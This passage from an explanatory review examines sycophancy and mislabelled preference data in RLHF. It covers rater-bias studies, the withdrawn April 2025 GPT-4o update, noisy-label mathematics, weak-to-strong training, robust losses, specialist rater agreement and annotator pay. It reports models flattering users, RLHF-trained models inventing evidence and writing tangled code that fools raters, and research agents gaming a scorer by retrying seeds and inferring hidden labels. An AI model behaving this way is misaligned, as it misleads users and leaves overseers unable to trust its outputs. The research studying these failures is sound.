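In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowd workers had chosen between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then calculated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more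 than about six percentage points.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested crowd workers on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the workers chose, without using the internet, between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so their errors are better evidence that they struggled to tell good arguments from bad ones than that they liked flattery.

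The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in two checks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied it to the Anthropic data and two other collections. For each collection, they measured how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

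| Collection and who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data: crowd workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website, voting on replies | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters favour agreement only weakly, and in the Anthropic data they favour it more where the user was right than where the user had made an invalid moral claim. It is therefore hard to blame sycophancy simply on raters who like agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own prompts and favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found, but the three collections also differ in their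 prompts and models, so the fact that voters judge replies to their own prompts may not fully explain the difference.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more clearly than agreement on substance.

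If most users in the data are right, agreement and correctness usually occur together, and a reward model can learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data so that it contains enough cases in which the user needs correcting. This works only if someone can identify those cases, and on technical subjects that may take a specialist.

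### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic model to ChatGPT users and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's tests had shown before the release.

The update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

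Before the release, the standard automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested people liked it. OpenAI's in-house testers, who were experienced designers of model behaviour, were less comfortable. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

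OpenAI weighed users' approval against a few testers' vague unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, it called the release "the wrong call" and said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

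Ordinary users' lack of expertise does not seem to have been the main problem in this case, since they could recognise flattery when they looked for it. In the five-level study, ordinary participants could distinguish supportive replies from sycophantic ones. User feedback was also among the signals that alerted OpenAI over that first weekend, whereas the in-house testers had noticed only that something was off.

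A badly chosen signal explains more than raters' lack of expertise does. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply to their own message at that moment, not whether the reply was honest or left them better off a week later. Specialists pressing the same button in their own chats might well have rewarded the same flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy influenced participants with different personalities, backgrounds and levels of familiarity with AI, though they did not compare professions.

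Some of the harm may still have taken expertise to notice. A clinician might see that a kind-sounding reply feeds a delusion when the user and most other readers would not. OpenAI's account gives no evidence on this, because the testers it describes were experts in model behaviour, not mental health. For plain flattery, a cheaper remedy is to show the conversation to an ordinary person other than the user and ask whether the reply was honest.

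## What training does with mistaken labels

A reward model can learn to rank answers correctly even when a third of its preference labels are wrong, if the mistakes are random. When raters keep making the same mistake, the reward model learns the mistake too, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose attentive raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε, for instance because someone clicked the wrong button. A label for A can come about in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label does not flip, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the rater prefers B and it does, which has probability ε(1 − p). Together these give

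observed share for A = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

When ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the observed share rises with p and is above 50% exactly when p is. Random flips move every comparison closer to a tie, but with enough labels they never reverse the result. If ε is one half, the labels are random and don't depend on p.

If 73 in 100 raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1. If one label in five flips, only 64 in 100 labels favour A, and the learned gap shrinks to 0.57. A gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. The responses keep the same order, but the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect it, where ε is the fraction of labels that flip. That is about 2.8 times as many when a fifth of the labels flip and 25 times as many when two-fifths do.

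Estimates of the error rate differ. *PORT* (2026) cites studies suggesting that 20% to 40% of the labels in commonly used preference datasets are wrong, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. A developer could tolerate any of these rates if the errors were random, but raters who favour long, assertive or agreeable answers make systematic errors.

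### A bias that raters share

Let q be the quality of an answer, and let t be 1 if it sounds assertive and 0 if it doesn't. If raters give assertive answers a bonus b, they choose A with probability

σ(q_A − q_B + b(t_A − t_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of q + bt. A reward model trained on these choices will therefore learn the bonus along with the quality, and more data will only make its estimate of the bonus more precise. The policy can then raise its score by giving better answers or by sounding surer, and on questions it can't answer any better, it can do so only by sounding surer.

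In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how far training can magnify such a bonus. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If one kind of answer always scores higher by b, training multiplies its odds by e^(βb).

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, which is a reward gap of 0.5. With β at 4, training raises the odds of agreeing from 1:4 to about 7.4:4, so the model agrees 65% of the time and the raters' mild preference has become its usual behaviour. If the model had initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to just 0.7%.

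Shapira and colleagues also measured real rewards, which vary from answer to answer. For each question in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement but reduced it on the others, which were the majority, so harder optimisation is not harmful in itself.

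The average score can mislead when training optimizes very strongly for reward, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since that person may share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims fit that conjecture.

### When more raters help

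If five raters judge a pair independently and each is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵.

If five raters judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is 83.7% when each rater is right 70% of the time, but 31.7% when each is right 40% of the time.

Average accuracy above 50% does not guarantee that a bigger panel is worthwhile. In the last row of the table, raters average 70%, but they are right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the pairs and 30% of the time on the remaining third, where the wrong answer is more convincing.

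| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 40% on every pair | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 90% on two-thirds of pairs, 30% on the rest | 71.5% | 67.2% |

A vote among five of these uneven raters is hardly more accurate than a single rater, and a vote among 25 is less accurate. On the hard third of the pairs, a single rater gives the right label 30% of the time, while the panel of 25 does so less than 2% of the time. When raters make errors on the same pairs, the errors are *correlated*, and voting makes them more consistent instead of removing them.

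A developer can't find the errors that raters share by checking how often they agree, because raters who fall for the same answer agree with one another. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for learning from several imperfect sources of labels. Disagreements among the sources reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common. Raters can also share an error without sharing a belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in the raters' state can produce correlated errors, which the reward model learns and training amplifies.

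Before paying for more votes on each pair, a developer should use gold labels for each kind of question to find where raters are right less than half the time. Where they are right more than half the time, extra votes help, but the reward model already averages over many similar pairs, so labelling new pairs may be a better use of the money.

### Training a model to win raters' approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two small, now old models with about seven billion parameters each, a Llama 2 model for a reading task and a DeepSeek-Coder model for programming.

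The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had set the gold label. The programming problems came from APPS, where problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

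The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages, and the "general" one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

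Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, written by the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written each one. For reading, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

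| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise in false approvals.

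On the reading task, both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models' evidence was more convincing. In an answer about open-access publishing, one trained model supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. They no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an answer, and their reasoning errors were subtler.

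The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters resorted to writing tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters saw more easily that it was wrong because it was clearly laid out and failed the first test they tried.

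The raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not simply become careless. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after training. The researchers also tried training models on the gold labels instead. On the 160 questions they checked, correctness improved and false approvals rose far less. One detector could spot deliberately planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the code from this experiment.

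### Time limits, small models and missing stories

Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, but the raters had three minutes. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and with more time they might have noticed the invented quotations. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why false approvals rose, though it may have made the rise larger. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the raters' skill, so their figures don't show how specialists would have fared.

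A more serious objection is that the models had limited ability. The reading model initially answered about 52% of two-option questions correctly, hardly better than guessing, so it was not in the intermediate range. A model that can't find the right answer can win more approval only by arguing more persuasively, while a more capable one could also win it by being right.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in December 2025, showed that the reading task had been even harder than it looked, because the experiment's code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the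 text. In repeat runs with the original code, the model being trained ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must explain some of the difference from the original result.

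They did not repeat the tests with human raters or re-run the task-specific version. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't re-run that training either. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but few developers would deliberately hide the text from the model they are training.

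The original experiment is therefore good evidence that, when the model can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish it from wrong ones, training produces persuasive answers that fool real people. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a well-built system. In the intermediate range, the model can often find the right answer, so even a reward based on plausibility may favour true answers if they are easier to argue for. The danger is greatest on questions that the model still gets wrong and its raters can't check.

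### When a strong model outgrows a weak teacher

A trained model can also turn out more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having small models stand in for human raters. They trained a small model on gold labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on gold labels. The measure of success is

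gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on gold labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the gold-label model. A student that copied its teacher would also score 60% and so recover none of the gap.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. But they typically recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

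A strong student can beat its teacher because it already knows a good deal about the subject from its earlier training. The labels mainly show it which of the things it knows are wanted. Whether it also picks up the teacher's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them, as Burns and colleagues showed in a simplified experiment on science questions. They compared three kinds of label:

- When the teacher's errors followed a pattern that the student could reproduce exactly, the student did hardly better than the teacher.
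- When the labels were just as inaccurate but the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When the researchers added random errors to a teacher's predictable ones, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. Training had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

In a more extreme test, the researchers included the teacher's label in each question, which made the label trivial to copy. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero.

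Models may easily learn the mistakes in human feedback. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a rater's preference for long or assertive answers is easy to predict from the answer alone. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors much more easily than their student models imitated the errors of small teacher models. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, but that result may depend on the odd mistakes small models make and may not apply to human mistakes.

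Longer training can make the student copy more of the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires gold labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help in every setting, and it carries a risk in feedback training because it can reinforce the model's judgement over the rater's when the model is wrong.

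Another option is to train only on questions easy enough for ordinary raters to label correctly, but this doesn't reliably fix a model's mistakes on difficult ones. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, although harder examples generally helped.

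The match between teacher and student also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) linked these gains to how much the two models' knowledge complements each other's, as well as to the teacher's accuracy. Li and Cai give a mathematical example of two cases in which the teachers are equally inaccurate on average, but the student's error is twice as large in one case. In the better case, the student doesn't learn most of the teacher's error because it can't represent that kind of error. The most accurate raters therefore don't always provide the labels that produce the best model.

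For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data.

The 97% is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some retried random starting points until they got a good score, and others worked out the hidden labels from changes in their scores. The models were also small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. When the team tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points,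 which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own judgement well enough, so another attempt may succeed.

### Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

The method that failed to transfer to Sonnet 4 estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts training accordingly. Many researchers have built such corrections into the *loss*, the total penalty that training reduces. Most have used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a reward model, using a penalty of the same Bradley–Terry form.

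The simplest correction, cDPO, replaces each firm label with a softer one. If the developer thinks 20% of labels are wrong, a vote for A counts as 80% for A and 20% for B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, went further with a loss called rDPO, which cancels the effect of random flips on average:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the label as given − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

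With ε at 0.2, the correction changes the penalty for a label of A from 0.31 to −0.02 and the penalty for a label of B from 1.31 to 1.65. If A is really better, four labels in five are A and one in five is B, so the average corrected penalty is 0.31, the same as with clean labels. But the correction also increases sensitivity to chance, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies every fluctuation, tenfold at ε = 0.45.

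Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO handled noisy labels better than plain DPO on a film-review task and on Anthropic's preference data. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, later trained three small models on a standard preference dataset and compared rDPO and cDPO with plain DPO on seven benchmarks. Of the 21 comparisons for each method, rDPO won only 7 and cDPO only 3.

Both corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and they can do harm when that assumption fails. Suppose raters choose the right answer only 35% of the time on some kind of question because the wrong one sounds better. A correction that assumes 20% random flips will estimate the true preference for the right answer as (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6, or 25%, which strengthens the raters' mistake.

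Newer methods therefore let the error rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the probability of a flipped label depend on the item. Cho and colleagues' method uses the policy's preference as evidence of whether a label is correct. Training reinforces a label that strongly matches that preference, partly reverses one that strongly conflicts with it, and treats the pair more like a tie when the policy has no clear preference. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, this method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, against 55.5% for the next best method.

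In the intermediate range, the policy is right more often than ordinary raters, which is a good reason to give its judgment some weight. But its preference is poor evidence against a bias it has already learned from them. Cho and colleagues report that their method stays stable in tests for this kind of self-confirmation. However, they checked some of the results with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may favor the same features as the policy. Burns and colleagues tried a different approach, a noise-resistant loss, in their weak-to-strong experiments and saw no improvement.

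A developer who can identify a bias in the ratings can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires a program that can reliably tell when an answer endorses a user's false belief. A bias toward longer answers is easier to correct because length is easier to measure. But correcting for wrong answers that raters approve because they can't check them would require a program that recognises wrong answers, and a developer with such a program would have little need for the raters.

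Gold labels are the remaining option, and a modest number may be enough. Li and Cai prove that, for a simple kind of learner, the number of gold labels needed to decide how much to trust each source depends on the number of sources and how much their effects on the student differ, not on the student's size. Choosing among four groups of raters could therefore take far fewer gold labels than training a model from scratch on gold labels alone. Large language models are more complex learners, so the exact result may not hold for them.

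## Specialists as raters: accuracy, disagreement and cost

Developers usually get gold labels from specialists. But specialists disagree with one another and make mistakes, and a single verdict can cost hundreds of dollars. On some questions, their training also doesn't make them better judges than other people. For example, a dermatologist can tell better than most people whether a mole looks dangerous, but not whether a joke is offensive.

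### When a specialist's verdict should count for more

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, *extension*, raters stand in for the developers, who can't judge every output themselves. A good rater gives the verdict the developers would have given, and the developers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

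In the second role, raters supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. The developers have a reason to change their minds when the raters disagree with them. In the third role, raters have *authority*. A representative group settles a question on which reasonable people differ, and the developers accept the result because of who decided it, much as they would accept a vote.

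A specialist's judgment should take precedence over a layperson's when the label is evidence about a fact in the specialist's field, but it should count the same as anyone else's when the label is evidence about public opinion. The examples in this table are Coyne's.

| Question about an output | Role of the label | Who should judge | Is agreement among raters a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the medication dose right? | Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the field | Yes |
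| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample | No |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | A random, representative sample | No |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Yes |

The last column matters because developers often drop raters who disagree with the rest. This makes sense for questions about doses, but for offensiveness it removes the minority views the developer was trying to measure.

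A single reply can raise several of these questions. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug because of a side effect. A pharmacist can say whether stopping is dangerous, but the patient should decide how much discomfort is worth putting up with, and how chatty the reply should be is mostly up to the developer. If the pharmacist records only an overall preference, the reward model can't separate the pharmacist's knowledge from personal taste.

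Coyne therefore recommends asking about each quality separately, with its own raters and its own way of checking and combining their answers. This takes more computing, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne argues mainly from principle but cites one experimental study in which separate ratings worked better than overall ones.

### Trained and lay readers of fiction

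Fiction is harder to place in this scheme because trained and lay readers often want different things from it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had both groups compare short passages that trained writers and AI models had written in the styles of well-known authors, without telling them which were which. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the lay readers' verdicts were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI passages, and the lay readers shifted in the same direction.

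The trained readers objected to something in the prompted passages that lay readers either missed or didn't mind. They stopped objecting when the writing changed, so they were not simply hostile to AI writing. A developer who had asked only lay readers would have had much weaker evidence that the prompted passages needed work.

Whether to prefer the trained readers' ratings depends on what is being rated. How closely a passage resembles an author's style is close to a factual question, and years of close reading should help a person judge it. Whether the passage is enjoyable depends on who will read it. A company that makes bedtime stories would have good reason to follow the ratings of lay readers or their children, but a literary publisher would not.

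### How professionals judge one another's work

Most professional work also mixes facts and taste. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

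For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's version with the human one. They saw the request and its reference files, ranked the unlabelled versions and wrote a justification. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Three people graded each of a model's three versions per task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

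To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

1 − |first score − second score|.

Agreement between two raters is scored as 100% if they pick the same winner, 0% if they pick opposite winners, and 50% if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Average agreement was 70.8% among the professionals and 65.7% between the professionals and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Both figures exclude 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't handle reliably.

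### What 71% agreement implies

Whenever two specialists pick opposite winners, at least one of them is wrong. With agreement at 70.8%, there are 29.2 disagreements per 100 pairs of verdicts, and so at least 29.2 errors among those 200 verdicts. The specialists' average accuracy therefore can't be higher than 85.4%. (Ties don't change this limit if a tie also counts as half right.)

A more likely figure comes from assuming that each specialist is right with probability a and that they make their mistakes independently. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

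agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Setting this equal to 0.708 gives *a* ≈ 0.82. If the remaining 18% of labels are wrong at random, a developer needs about 2.4 times as many labels to detect the same preference as they would if every label were correct.

Their accuracy could be much lower than 82% if they make the same mistakes, such as giving too much credit for a smart layout.

The same calculation makes the automated grader look somewhat worse than its agreement rate suggests. If its errors are independent of the specialists', agreeing with them 65.7% of the time implies an accuracy of about 74%. The grader then trails the specialists by eight points in accuracy, compared with five in agreement. Even a perfect judge would agree with these specialists only 82% of the time, so a developer shouldn't expect close to 100% agreement from any grader.

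All of this assumes that one version is better. The graders also considered style, format and relevance, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Two accountants might both notice that one spreadsheet has a wrong total and the other an ugly layout, but make different choices because they weigh those faults differently. Asking them about the total and the layout separately would show whether they disagree about the facts.

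A simple preference also doesn't show how bad the worse version is. Patwardhan and colleagues had other specialists re-rate cases that were all originally labelled as losses for GPT-5. In 23% of these ratings, the new specialist thought GPT-5's version was better. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ratings, roughly 3% of the total, covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most of the rest called GPT-5's version acceptable but weaker than the human one.

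Agreement in feedback training may well be lower than 71%. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Models have improved a lot since, and in a 2026 *GDPval* poster the best of them won or tied about 74% of comparisons. Raters in feedback training also usually compare two outputs from the same family of models, and these are likely to be more alike than a model's work and a person's.

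### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists also make mistakes on exam questions with definite answers, where taste matters much less. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and they competed for a prize pool of $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set.

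Checking questions was much quicker than writing them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers spent three to five minutes on each question, and they did not have to solve questions that would take longer than five minutes. The makers then offered rewards to members of the public who found errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page (2025), they removed every correctly flagged error before finalizing the set in April 2025.

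Many errors seem to have survived. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites that audit, provides a checked and corrected version of the exam and a separate set of disputed questions for others to help resolve.

The 30% figure covers only two subjects, so it isn't an estimate for the whole exam. "Likely wrong" is also the auditors' judgement, which could be mistaken. Still, even half that rate would be high for questions that specialists wrote in their own fields and other people reviewed. In five minutes, a reviewer can notice an ambiguous question or an implausible answer, but can't redo a long derivation.

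The way the makers chose questions probably raised the error rate too. They tested each submission on leading AI models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50. A model that is right 80% of the time will miss 190 of the other 950. It will also appear to miss nearly all of those 50, because its answers won't match the specialists' answers. The filter therefore keeps about 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong answers, compared with 5% before filtering.

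If the model is right 95% of the time, the filter keeps only about 98 questions, and just over half of those have wrong keys. The specialists are as careful as before, but the model makes fewer real mistakes for the filter to find.

The same thing happens in feedback training when a developer collects the cases in which a specialist and the model disagree. Most of these cases will be the model's mistakes early in the intermediate range, but a large share will be the specialist's mistakes near the top. Always training on the specialist's verdict would then teach the model some of those mistakes. A second specialist should review these cases before they become gold labels, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model.

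The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes it in the firm's current index and lists the original exam as a legacy test. The makers may have dropped some sound questions too, so the reduction from 2,500 questions to 1,000 doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

### Advertised and actual pay

Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit specialists and sell their work to AI developers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the hourly rates that such platforms advertise. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the typical advertised rate in a field depended heavily on the platform.

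| Field | Highest platform median (advertised) | Lowest platform median (advertised) | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

The pay gap is partly due to platforms hiring in different countries. But even when the site counted only jobs open to US residents, one platform's median rate in the broad category of law, medicine and finance was 12.5 times another's. The jobs may also differ in difficulty and required experience, so a higher rate does not guarantee a better label.

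Some individual listings offer more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. Most specialists earn less than these top rates. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives a reported average of $110 an hour at Mercor in October 2026.

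OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. AI Productivity reports that Mercor cut the rate on a labelling project for Meta from $21 to $16 an hour. The gap is much wider worldwide, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. It reports that workers with PhD-level qualifications in rich countries can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour on rare specialised tasks, while people doing general data work often get A$6 a day or less.

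An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. *I Work in Hollywood* describes its writer's 20 hours of unpaid tests before getting a contract at $52 an hour. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a television writer, switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions to look faster, and kept working unpaid after the time limit ran out. The recorded time per task is then too short, and a developer who uses it to set the next deadline will set it too tight.

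### The cost of one reviewed label

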